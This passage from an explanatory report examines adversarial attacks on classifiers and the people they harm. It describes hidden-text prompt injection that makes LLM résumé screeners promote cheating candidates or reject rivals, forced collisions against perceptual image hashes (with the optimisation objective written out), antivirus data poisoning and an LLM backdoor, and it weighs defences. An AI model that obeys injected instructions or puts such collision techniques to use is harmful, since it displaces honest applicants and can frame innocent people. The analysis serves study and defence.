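The attacks also promoted candidates who were plainly unsuitable. Three people with hiring experience judged 61 pairs, and all three rejected the candidate in 19 of them. The models rejected 95% of these candidates when there was no attack. The attacks raised 42% to a potential or strong match, averaged over all models and attacks.

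Even without an attack, the models often disagreed. In a separate comparison of 463 pairs, one small DeepSeek model labelled 80% of candidates a potential or strong match, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave those labels to 20%. An honest applicant's chances may therefore depend more on which model the employer chose than on whether other applicants cheat.

### Defences that reject honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tried two defences on a small open model. One adds an instruction to give the label "not match" to anyone who tries to cheat. The other retrains the model to recognise instructions that don't belong in the document.

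| Defence | Attack success rate | Honest applicants labelled a match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Added instruction | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Retraining | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

The defences cut the attack success rate by 10.1, 15.4 and 26.3 percentage points. But with both in place, the model rejected about two fifths of the honest applicants it would otherwise have accepted. The added instruction barely helped against the false notice, which still succeeded 81% of the time.

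Whether this is a good trade depends on how many applicants cheat. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden text in about 1% of the real résumés it examined. If 100 of 10,000 applicants used attacks like those in the experiment, the two defences together would stop about 26 of them from getting a higher label and would reject about 1,900 honest applicants.

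Some of those 1,900 may have been poor matches, because Mu and colleagues used the unprotected model's labels as the standard. But the imbalance is so large that an employer who adopted both defences would probably still harm more honest applicants than the attackers do.

Someone able to edit a rival's résumé could also exploit the instruction to reject cheats by adding an obvious manipulation, which might lead the model to reject the rival. The experiment covered only candidates who promoted themselves.

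### The applicants who lose their place

An applicant who tricks a hiring classifier into labeling them a strong match usually harms other applicants, but only if places are limited. An employer with five interview slots gives one to the attacker instead of someone else, while an employer who interviews every strong match wastes some time on the attacker but turns nobody away.

Baxi, Xu and colleagues studied rankings, where one candidate can rise only if others fall, in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026). They asked two models to rank ten made-up résumés for an IT support job. Some résumés had an extra sentence that either praised the candidate or told the model to treat the candidate as better than the others.

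When all ten candidates had the same experience and one had the extra sentence, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up by about four places on average, whether the sentence was praise or the instruction. This is close to the limit, because a candidate who starts in a random place can gain at most 4.5 places on average. GPT-4o-mini moved the candidate up by 0.6 places for praise and 2.4 for the instruction.

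In another test, half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five. On DeepSeek-V3.2, a less experienced candidate who used the instruction gained 6.5 places on average. The five less experienced candidates can't have started lower than eighth on average, so those who used the instruction must have finished between first and second on average. Baxi and colleagues understate this result when they write that such candidates "occasionally" outrank more experienced ones.

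The advantage shrank as more candidates added the sentence, and on DeepSeek-V3.2 it approached zero once about eight in ten did. Part of the decline is arithmetic, because if k of N equally good candidates add the sentence, they can gain at most (N − k)/2 places on average. In a pool of ten, the limit is 4.5 places if one candidate adds it, 2.5 if five do and 1 if eight do.

The collapse is less reassuring for the candidates who stay honest. If those who cheat gain g places each on average, every honest candidate loses on average

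k × g / (N − k)

In a strict ranking, total losses must equal total gains, so when eight of ten candidates gain an average of a quarter of a place by hiding text, the two honest ones lose an average of one place. Baxi and colleagues did not measure the effect on honest candidates. If only about 1% of applicants hide text, an applicant who does will usually be the only one in a small pool, which is when hiding text works best.

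This victim is whichever applicant would otherwise have had the last place on the shortlist, and the attacker doesn't choose who that is. That person has no reason to suspect an attack and so is unlikely to appeal. The employer may discover the deception at the interview or later, but by then the displaced applicant may have taken another job.

### Getting a particular applicant rejected

An insider can choose who is harmed. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models as résumé screeners, using 56 made-up résumés for 14 jobs, to see how they handled requests that staff had no authority to make. When given only the hiring rule, the models complied with 65% of unauthorised requests to drop a requirement and shortlist a candidate. Rules about who may change what cut this to 6%, and marking the user's text as a request cut it to about 1%.

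Roy and colleagues tested the opposite request, to reject a qualified candidate, only with both protections in place, so the experiment doesn't measure how often someone could get a rival rejected by an unprotected screener. With the protections, the models obeyed authorised users far more often than unauthorised ones. This doesn't protect candidates from a manager who abuses their authority, and Roy and colleagues note that a system can correctly follow an administrator's improper request.

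A reviewer might catch a forced label by reading the model's reasons. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed the decision, the model's justification had new faults. Sometimes the reasons contradicted the decision, and a careful reviewer could notice that. In other cases the model changed its description of the candidate's qualifications to fit the new decision, so a reviewer would have to check the résumé to see the error. The model may also influence reviewers. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from language models changed the decisions of the people who reviewed them.

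### Labels that deny, accuse, overlook or admit

Hiring decisions mostly deny people something. Other labels accuse a person, miss someone's need or let the wrong person in.

| Wrong label | Victim | Who could cause it | Can the victim recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit or insurance refused | Applicant | A broker or clerk who alters the file, or someone who poisons the training data | Often, by appealing or reapplying, but a house sale may have fallen through |
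| Fraud | Customer or firm | Someone who can make payments from or to the account | The account, usually; missed payments and lost trust, only partly |
| Insider threat | Employee | A colleague with access to the employee's computer or login | The job, sometimes; a reputation, less easily |
| Match to illegal images | Owner of the account or device | Someone who sends an altered picture, or who controls the list of known images | The account, sometimes; exposure or an arrest cannot be undone |
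| No disease | Patient | Someone who alters the scan or the training labels | Only if a doctor notices in time |
| Identity confirmed | The person impersonated | The impostor | Money, often; private information, no |

The entries on insurance, fraud and insider threats are hypothetical. Experiments have often used loan files, but the attacks on Lending Club data tried to get bad applications approved, which harms the lender. An attacker who wanted a good application refused would have to shift the classifier's decision the other way, so those success rates do not apply.

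Marshall and colleagues also tell designers to ask what would trick a service into denying access to legitimate users. In one of their examples, a group of trolls misuses certain words until the system bans those words, which shuts out people whose names contain them. Marshall and colleagues report no experiment on this.

Accusations are more likely to get a second look than reassuring labels. A bank that has flagged an account as fraudulent has a reason to investigate before it loses a customer. A hospital has less reason to re-examine a scan labelled healthy, the label that false training data produced in the chest X-ray study. The harm from a false all-clear comes from doing nothing, which counts as acting on the label, so the chance of action in the formula is close to 1 unless someone intervenes. With the invented success rate of 20% and harm of 500, the expected harm is 100 for an unchecked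 all-clear and 10 for an accusation if reviewers catch nine in ten false ones.

Victims also differ in how soon they find out. A refused applicant knows about the refusal, though perhaps not the reason. A patient may learn of a missed illness only when the symptoms get worse, and a person whose face was impersonated only when money is missing.

The same label also harms some people more than others. Tan and colleagues point out that some groups are more vulnerable to a system's errors, and that people who can choose to deal with a human instead are better protected. A three-day block on a bank account is a nuisance for someone with savings elsewhere, but someone without them could miss a rent payment. When an attack affects a whole group, the total harm also grows with the number of members. If one label does 30 units of harm to each victim and another does 500 units to a single victim, the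 first does more harm in total once it reaches 17 people.

### Forced matches to illegal images

Among labels that accuse, researchers have tested matches to illegal images most directly. Online services look for known images of child sexual abuse with a perceptual hash function, H, which turns a picture into a short string of numbers. Unlike the hash functions of cryptography, it gives similar-looking pictures the same or similar strings. The system reports a match when

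d(H(x), h) ≤ τ for at least one h in the database

where d is the distance between two strings and τ is the threshold. In effect the classifier has two labels, "match" and "no match". An attacker who wants a match can aim for whichever database entry is easiest to reach.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, attacked NeuralHash, which Apple had designed to check photographs on their way to its iCloud storage service. A neural network computes 128 features of a picture and combines them into 96 weighted sums, y₁ to y₉₆. Each bit of the hash records whether one sum is positive. To force a chosen hash, the attacker minimises

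(1/96) · Σ max(0, −y_i·b_i) − λ·SSIM(x', x)

Here b_i is +1 if bit i of the chosen hash is 1, and −1 if it is 0. The first term falls to zero as the sums take the right signs. SSIM measures how similar the altered picture x' looks to the original x, and equals 1 when the two are identical. The weight λ sets how much this similarity counts.

Struppek and colleagues used the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures as a stand-in for the real database and altered 10,000 other pictures, trying to make each match the closest hash. They succeeded with 90.81% of the pictures, after about 1,190 steps on average. The mean structural similarity (SSIM) between the altered pictures and the originals was 0.96, although some altered pictures had visible patches of colour.

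Apple withdrew its plan after strong criticism, but more than 150 organisations use Microsoft's PhotoDNA, according to the European Commission. PhotoDNA relies on ordinary image processing instead of a neural network, so an attacker has no network gradient to follow. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues instead estimated a gradient from random changes to the picture, as query attacks on classifiers do. They forced matches on both PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ, though PDQ was somewhat more resistant.

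In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) derived a mathematical description of PhotoDNA that matches its output on a large set of test images. The hash depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, and it changes in straight-line segments as those sums change. Their attacks succeed close to 100% of the time and take seconds or minutes on a laptop. They conclude that it is easy to incriminate someone by sending them an altered picture.

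### From a match to an accusation

That conclusion covers the first factor in the formula better than the second. The victim has to keep and upload the picture, and the technology blog Educated Guesswork points out that this won't happen if it obviously shows abuse. The picture therefore has to look innocent, and it will also look innocent to a person who checks the match. Apple's plan also required several matches before anyone could decrypt and review the pictures.

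Prokos and colleagues agree that human checks make the attack less effective where a service can see its users' files. US providers must look at suspected abuse images before they report them. But providers often ban the accounts of people they have reported, even when the police find that the match was false. A victim may therefore lose years of email and photographs because of a reviewer's mistake, even if they are never charged.

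Human review protects people less when the scanning takes place on their own devices, as several governments have considered for encrypted messages. In such a system, the provider can see only the files that match. If an attacker forces an innocent picture to match, the picture is exposed to the provider before a reviewer can dismiss it. Prokos and colleagues give the example of a political campaign image.

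Struppek and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a government alters pictures that are popular among its critics, spreads them on social media and uses the matches to find out who has them. Reviewing the matches does not protect the critics, because the government controls the review. These scenarios are hypothetical, but the forced matches they rely on have been produced in experiments.

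An attacker can also tamper with the database. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), someone can alter an image before its hash enters the database, so that the hash matches that of an innocent picture. The victim's unaltered copy of that picture then triggers a match. This resembles data poisoning, since the attacker never needs access to the victim's files. Anyone who checks only the victim's picture for tampering will find none.

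A victim's chance of clearing their name depends partly on how reliable officials believe a match is. The European Commission has repeated an estimate that PhotoDNA produces no more than one false match in 50 billion. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) traces this figure to a 2019 report by one of PhotoDNA's creators, but the report does not explain how he arrived at it.

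They also found false matches between unaltered pictures. With NeuralHash, different faces shared a hash after about 65,000 pictures, whereas a 96-bit hash should require about 280 trillion in theory. Apple reproduced their results. An investigator who trusts the Commission's figure would have little reason to consider a chance match or a forged one.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which uses image matching to get abuse material taken down, disputes much of the criticism. It called some claims erroneous or misleading in an open letter from academics that raised the risk of framing. It cites more than ten years of experience and millions of images and videos removed. That record is good evidence that matching finds real abuse material, but it doesn't measure how often a forged match would get past a reviewer.

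## Have such attacks been used against real people or firms?

Attackers have made real classifiers give labels they chose, but in the confirmed cases they used doctored files, bought photographs, wigs, masks and generated faces rather than computed perturbations. The computed attacks on working products were tests by researchers. People disagree about whether the confirmed cases include no computed attacks because real attackers don't need them or because nobody would notice them.

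### Harmless programs labelled as malware

The best-documented attack on firms happened in 2012 and 2013, when someone made antivirus programs flag harmless software. Eugene Kaspersky's *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015) describes its effect on his company, Kaspersky Lab. For several months, an unknown party sent antivirus companies copies of the Steam game client, Mail.ru's game centre and the Chinese messaging program QQ, each altered to include malicious code. The copies arrived through channels such as VirusTotal, a service that collects and shares suspicious files. Kaspersky Lab's systems correctly labelled them malicious and stored them. When the owners released new versions of the real programs, the systems flagged those too because they closely resembled the stored copies.

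This is data poisoning with "malicious" as the target label, and it works like the junk emails in the spam-filter experiment. There is no evidence that the attackers computed a perturbation, but Kaspersky concluded that they may have known how the detectors worked, because they put the malicious code exactly where automatic systems would look.

In March 2013, customers called Microsoft to complain that its antivirus program had quarantined a piece of printer code. Microsoft's head of malware research needed about six hours to find the cause, according to an August 2015 Reuters story published on iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. His team later found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad. Avast found doctored network drivers, and AVG received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years. The victims were the antivirus companies, the firms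 whose software they blocked and the customers who relied on it.

Nobody has identified the culprit. In the Reuters story, two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky Lab of tricking rivals' programs in this way for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They said that Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his software. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said that it had been a victim itself. The former employees would not describe any particular attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer case. The accusation remains unproven, although several companies' accounts confirm that the attacks took place.

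At a private meeting in 2013, antivirus companies also considered the possibility that someone was testing the detectors to get their own malware past them. The makers of the harmless programs would then have been accidental victims.

A false label can spread because antivirus companies copy each other. Kaspersky Lab tested this in 2010 by declaring ten harmless files malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had done the same. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reports a similar test by a Russian competitor, Dr.Web, which sent slightly altered clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway. The attacks of 2012 and 2013 fooled both Kaspersky Lab and Microsoft, although Dr.Web's chief executive said that a company that analyses every file itself can't be fooled like this. The chief executive also doubted the accusation against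 Kaspersky Lab.

In another case, described in the vulnerability database AVID (2023), McAfee researchers found that someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one ransomware file into many variants. Some variants no longer ran but still got the label of the original ransomware family. The wrong labels did little obvious harm because nobody depends on broken ransomware files.

### Fraud against identity checks

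The confirmed attacks that harmed individuals are mainly frauds in which a criminal gets a face recognition system to confirm a false identity. From 2018, two people in China did this with a government service to issue false tax invoices. Biometric Update reports that they bought high-resolution photographs and animated them so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. Shanghai authorities prosecuted them. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* puts the value of the invoices at US$76.2 million. A fraudster doesn't necessarily earn the full value of a false invoice, though some later accounts treat a similar figure as the amount stolen.

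The U.S. Department of Justice says that a man in California filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, he got past the identity check run by the company ID.me by forging driving licences that combined other people's details with photographs of himself in wigs, then wearing the same wig in the selfie he took for the check. He received at least $3.4 million, and a court later sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

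Neither the California fraud nor the Chinese one had to make the system mistake one face for another, as the laboratory attacks do. In the California case, the face comparison correctly matched two pictures of the same man, but the document check accepted a forged licence. In the Chinese case, the pictures showed the people whose identities the fraudsters used, but the system accepted animated photographs as live faces.

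Cases from 2025 and 2026 are similar. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to summarise news reports. Its entry *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) describes local government employees in Wenzhou, China, who clocked in absent colleagues by wearing printed masks of their faces. The victim was the employer. Another entry, *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026), describes a group that used generated faces to pass telephone companies' checks, take over victims' phone lines and get into their financial accounts. According to the company Brownpipe, another Brazilian group imitated people's faces to enter their accounts on the government's GOV.BR platform. A generated face copies the victim's whole appearance, so it is closer to a mask than to a small perturbation.

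By number of attempts, the most common real attack may be the hidden text that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in real résumés.

### Tests on working products

MITRE ATLAS marks each case as an incident or an exercise, and the computed attacks in the table below are all exercises. The table also includes a test of Cylance's antivirus program, which Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) describe in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, and a test by iProov (2025), a company that sells face verification.

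| System | Label the testers got | Method | Computed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint's email filter, 2019 | Malicious email accepted | Built a surrogate from scores that the filter left in email headers, and used it to design emails | Partly |
| Commercial face identification service, 2020 | A chosen wrong identity | Optimised a pattern on a surrogate and printed it | Yes |
| Kaspersky's malware detector, 2021 | "Clean" for most of the altered malware | Gradient attack on a surrogate, then transfer | Yes |
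| Cylance's antivirus program | "Clean" for malware | Added text from the product's own list of harmless features | No |
| Mobile identity check, 2025 | "Live", with a false identity confirmed | Fed a face-swapped video into the phone's camera software | No |

These tests had no victims. They show that computed attacks can work on commercial products, but not how often they fail, because the catalogue includes only successful attacks.

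### Do attackers need to compute anything?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics because these take fewer resources. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). A security company gave them data from its phishing detector, which had been unsure about 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The team looked closely at a few of the others and found decades-old tricks.

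Working systems are also harder to attack than a single model in a laboratory. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, which combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that rely on many queries, and results are delayed, so an attacker can't easily tell which change helped. Skilled attackers may not need an algorithm to find changes that work. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past an unseen detector, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their own expertise and needed 320 and 608 queries.

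The phishing data is weaker evidence than it looks because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. An attacker who computes a perturbation can aim for high confidence in the wrong label, as Carlini and Wagner did. The detector would have passed such a page as legitimate, and no expert would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues end by saying that they can't yet prove their claim.

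Later work has added little to this evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases. Even proof that nobody uses gradients would not rule out computed attacks, because gradients are only one way to compute a perturbation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best one.

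### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff and colleagues go further and advise most companies not to pay for a robust model, meaning one that altered inputs can't easily fool. Such models cost more to train and are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by switching to the robust model. If every error costs the company the same, and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even when

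z = p · A

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate.

The answer changes if errors caused by attacks cost more than ordinary ones. Writing c_a for the cost of an error caused by an attack and c_n for that of an ordinary error, the same comparison gives

z = c_a · p · A / ( c_n · (1 − p) + c_a · p )

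If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can be up to 8.7 percentage points less accurate, rather than 0.95. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. The result depends just as much on p, which they estimate by judgement because nobody has measured it.

The calculation also includes only the company's own costs. A lender that wrongly refuses a good applicant loses the profit on one loan, but the applicant may lose a house. An attack on one named person barely changes p. A company could therefore be right, by this calculation, not to use a robust model and still leave that person exposed.

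Raff and colleagues consider altered inputs from outsiders a realistic threat, but they think white-box attacks are impractical because anyone with the access they require has easier options. For example, someone who can alter a patient's scan could change the medical record instead. A Microsoft exercise in MITRE ATLAS fits this argument. The testers computed their altered inputs only after they had got into the network and stolen the model, when a real intruder could have done plenty of other damage.

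Raff and colleagues' rating of poisoning as unrealistic, with a probability close to zero, is harder to accept. They searched for real cases of poisoning by outsiders and found none, but they took their cases mainly from MITRE ATLAS and left out those that relied on human effort alone. Their eight case studies do not include the antivirus attacks of 2012 and 2013, in which outsiders made several companies' products give false labels. They could fairly reply that a robust model might not have helped, since Kaspersky Lab's system was comparing files with a database.

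Their advice is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other firms' products. They expect computed attacks to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their ordinary security.

### Would anyone notice?

However, a successful attack may look like an ordinary mistake. Security executives told Reuters that the total damage from the antivirus attacks was hard to assess because antivirus programs raise false alarms for many other reasons. Microsoft learned of the printer problem because many customers complained at once. An attack on one applicant's file would produce only one refusal, so there would be no wave of complaints to prompt an investigation.

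The claim that victims rarely learn why they got a label is plausible, but it rests on reasoning rather than on a count of victims. If it is true, the public record overrepresents fraud, which comes to light because money goes missing and someone investigates. In the face recognition frauds, investigators found animated photographs, wigs and generated faces, which is fairly good evidence that people who steal this way use simple methods. It is much weaker evidence about attacks meant to get someone refused, accused or overlooked, because those may never be investigated.

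Most of the evidence that AI tools reduce the skill an attacker needs comes from face fraud. Simple methods were already cheap in 2023, when the Black Hat talk *The Living Dead* listed black-market prices of $5 for a set of identity photographs and $300 for software and lessons in animating them. iProov's testers used widely available face-swap tools, but they worked in a test environment (Mitchell, 2025, *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*). iProov also has a commercial interest in showing that identity checks can fail.

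Cheaper face swaps make fraud more likely, but they also give fraudsters less reason to compute a perturbation. AI coding agents could change that by running a computed attack for someone who doesn't understand how it works. No confirmed case shows anyone using an agent this way.

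## What protects the people exposed?

Operators can defend the model, its training data, or the decision that follows the label. Defending the model or the data makes a wrong label less likely. People who have already been mislabelled depend on safeguards around the decision. So do people harmed by a forged document or a generated face, because defences against small perturbations don't cover those attacks.

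### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training shows the model attacked inputs together with their correct labels. At each step, the developer runs a short attack such as PGD on a batch of training inputs, then adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the loss on the altered versions:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

The attack searches for the most damaging change within the limit ε, and training then makes that change less damaging. Over many rounds, this pushes the boundaries between labels away from the training inputs.

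It usually also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose two applications lie a distance of 1 apart and deserve different labels. A model that resisted every change of up to 0.6 would have to give both labels to the point midway between them, which is impossible. It must therefore mislabel one application or leave one open to attack. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes another explanation from earlier research. Some features help predict the label but change under tiny perturbations, so a robust model relies on them less and loses accuracy.

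*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of each of 186 adversarially trained models, published between 2018 and 2024, with that of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The table shows the average loss in accuracy.

| Pictures and limit on the change | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
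| CIFAR-10, distance of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The CIFAR-100 figure is probably too high, since it falls to 14.0 when only identical designs count. The best models also do much better than these averages. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.3% under attack. Accuracy under attack counts any wrong label as a failure, so a model may resist one particular label more often than this. Still, by the break-even rule of Raff and colleagues, a loss of 7.6 points would be worthwhile only if about 8% of inputs were attacks.

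Training a classifier against larger changes to pictures can make it less accurate on ordinary pictures while barely improving its accuracy under attack. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), using a stronger attack during training raised accuracy under attack from 50.7% to 50.9% but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 82.1% to 77.6%.

### Guarantees for a single input

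Adversarial training gives no proof of robustness, and a new attack may defeat a model that resisted all earlier ones, as happened with defensive distillation, another defense. Certified robustness guarantees that no change below a stated size can alter the label of a given input.

One method limits how fast the scores can change. If the lead of the correct label y over label k shrinks by at most L for each unit the input moves, k can't overtake it within a distance of

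r(k) = ( s(x, y) − s(x, k) ) / L

In the three-label system, the good application at (2, 1) scores 1 higher for "approve" than for "review". That lead shrinks by at most √2 per unit of change to the input, so changing the label to "review" takes a change of at least about 0.71. The lead over "refuse" is 6 and shrinks by at most 3 per unit, so changing the label to "refuse" takes a change of at least 2. An ordinary certificate gives only the smaller distance, 0.71, because it covers every wrong label.

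*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that nearly all standard networks without attention layers have some such limit L, but developers still have to know its value and keep it small. Multiplying the limits of the layers gives a valid value, but it is often so large that the guaranteed distance is too small to be useful. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this by building a network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs.

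On CIFAR-10, their largest model classified 92.7% of pictures correctly. It was also certified to a distance of 0.14 for 81.7% of pictures and to 0.42 for 55.8%. These distances are short, given that Carlini and Wagner needed an average of 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong label on an undefended network. On ImageNet, a model with two billion parameters classified 57.0% of pictures correctly and had 41.2% certified to 0.14. A version trained for a guarantee of 1 classified 41.0% correctly and had 22.4% certified. The median ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison classified 82.6% correctly.

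Randomised smoothing can turn any classifier into a certified one. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and returns the most common label. If σ is the spread of the noise and p(k) is the share of copies that get label k, then k can't win within

r(k) = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p(y)) − Φ⁻¹(p(k)) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.5, and 80% of the copies get "approve", 15% "review" and 5% "refuse". No change smaller than 0.47 can produce "review", and none smaller than 0.62 can produce "refuse". The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty because the shares are estimated from a finite sample.

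### Extra protection against the worst label

Cost-sensitive robustness assigns a cost to each kind of error and protects most strongly against those with the highest costs. The costs in this matrix are invented and reflect an applicant's interests.

| Correct label | Wrongly labelled "approve" | Wrongly labelled "review" | Wrongly labelled "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "approve" | – | 1 | 10 |
| "review" | 0 | – | 5 |
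| "refuse" | 0 | 0 | – |

The developer adds up the penalties for all the wrong labels that a limited attacker might reach, and trains the model to reduce the total. In the smoothing example, an attacker who can change the application by 0.5 may be able to reach "review" but cannot reach "refuse", so the application adds 1 to the total. If the attacker could reach both, the application would add 11.

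A lender would probably fill in the cost matrix differently, giving the highest cost to approving a bad loan. The costs determine whom the defence protects, so training on the lender's costs could leave good applicants less protected against a forced refusal.

Zhang and Evans published the first method of this kind with a guarantee in 2019, but it can't handle large networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced that method's calculations with randomised smoothing. In a test on CIFAR-10 with one source label and one target label, both methods certified more than 92% of the source label's pictures against the target. Overall accuracy was 61.2% with the older method and 80.9% with the newer one.

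When the limit was doubled to 0.5, the new method still certified 92.4%, compared with at most 58.0% for models trained to resist all wrong labels equally. Both approaches had an overall accuracy of about 67%, so the extra protection did not lower accuracy any further than smoothing already had. Smoothing itself lowers accuracy substantially from the more than 90% that ordinary networks reach on these pictures.

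Xin and colleagues also trained a model to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, penalising a missed malignancy ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The share of malignant lesions certified against the label "benign" rose to 34%, from 21% with the best ordinary robust training. But even without an attack, the model recognised only 41% of malignant lesions. Its overall accuracy was still 83% because most of the lesions were benign.

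All these methods cover only changes below a stated size. Printed glasses can exceed that limit by altering a few pixels a great deal, and a clerk can exceed it by replacing an income with any other number. A label that is guaranteed not to change can also be wrong. If false training data has caused the model to refuse a particular applicant, a certificate shows only that small changes to the application won't reverse the refusal. Average results can also hide a small group who get little protection because their data lie close to a decision boundary.

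### Protecting the training data

Provenance records show who supplied each training example and who changed it. If the operator discovers an attack, they can remove everything from the same source and retrain. The records help less when the system has to learn from data supplied by strangers, as a spam filter does. They also don't show whether a trusted employee had a good reason for changing a label.

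Outlier removal discards examples that look unusual or that the model fits badly. Poisoned pictures with correct labels may pass such a filter. Filtering is particularly unreliable for small groups because their genuine examples are unusual, so it may discard those examples instead of the poison. TRIM appears to have done this with one group of portraits.

Partitioning the training data limits how much any single record can affect the prediction. The operator sorts the records into, say, 100 partitions, trains a separate classifier on each and decides by a vote of their predictions. Each poisoned record can then change only one vote, provided it doesn't influence which partition the other records go into, as *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) explains.

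Changing one vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two. If the winning label has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, then m poisoned records can't change the result as long as

2m < v₁ − v₂

With 62 votes for "approve" and 38 for "refuse", an applicant is safe from 11 poisoned records, but 12 could produce a tie.

This count assumes that one false record is enough to change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many false labels each classifier can withstand. Suppose there are only 20 partitions, "approve" leads by 14 votes to 6, and changing each classifier's vote takes at least five false labels. An attacker must change four votes to force a tie, which takes at least 20 false labels rather than four. A few robust classifiers can therefore give a better guarantee than many weak ones.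 So far, the exact calculation works only for very wide networks.

Small groups benefit least from partitioning. In the census experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker used about 45 poisoned records against each group, roughly one per genuine member. If an operator spread 45 genuine members over 100 partitions, most partitions would contain none of them, and the classifiers would have little data on the group. A guarantee against 45 poisoned records would also need a lead of more than 90 votes. The proof by Jagielski and colleagues rules out any automatic defence for models that classify each group's members using only that group's examples.

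Partitioning is also impractical for large language models. To withstand the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used for their backdoor, an operator would need a lead of more than 500 votes, and so would have to train more than 500 models.

### Limits on attempts and a second proof of identity

Query limits make it harder for an attacker to learn from the system's answers. With a limit of 100 queries a day, an attack that relies only on the returned labels would take months. An attacker can get around the limit by using many accounts or a surrogate model. A saboteur who alters one file before it reaches the system doesn't need any queries.

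Limiting the number of attempts also helps at a door or a login. If each impersonation attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% in three attempts and 64% in 20.

Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a staff card or a code sent to a phone, means that fooling the face recognition system isn't enough. This helps only if the attacker can't forge or obtain the second proof too. The fraudster in California supplied a forged licence, and the Brazilian gang that took over phone lines could have received any codes sent to those lines.

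### Review and appeal

Human review works best if the reviewer sees the original evidence before the model's label and reasons. For an application, that means the documents the applicant sent, not just the record the classifier received. Comparing the two can reveal a field that someone altered before it reached the classifier. The reviewer doesn't need to understand machine learning to do this, but the comparison can't detect a poisoned model, because in that case the record is unaltered.

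Reviewing every label will be too expensive for most operators. Reviewing only adverse labels, such as "refuse" or "fraud", protects people who were denied something or accused. It doesn't protect a patient whom the model wrongly labels healthy, or an account holder when the model accepts an impostor. Checking a random 5% of healthy labels would catch only about one in 20 missed illnesses, but it could reveal that the mistakes are concentrated in one group.

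Appeals can catch cases that routine review missed. Running the same file through the same model again will normally give the same answer, so a useful appeal needs review by a person, an independent model or a version of the model trained before the suspected attack. Appeals don't help victims who don't know that anything went wrong, such as a patient with a false all-clear or an applicant who lost a place to someone who cheated.

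Automatic screening for cheats is a poor substitute for review, given how many honest applicants the résumé defences rejected.

### Counting errors by group

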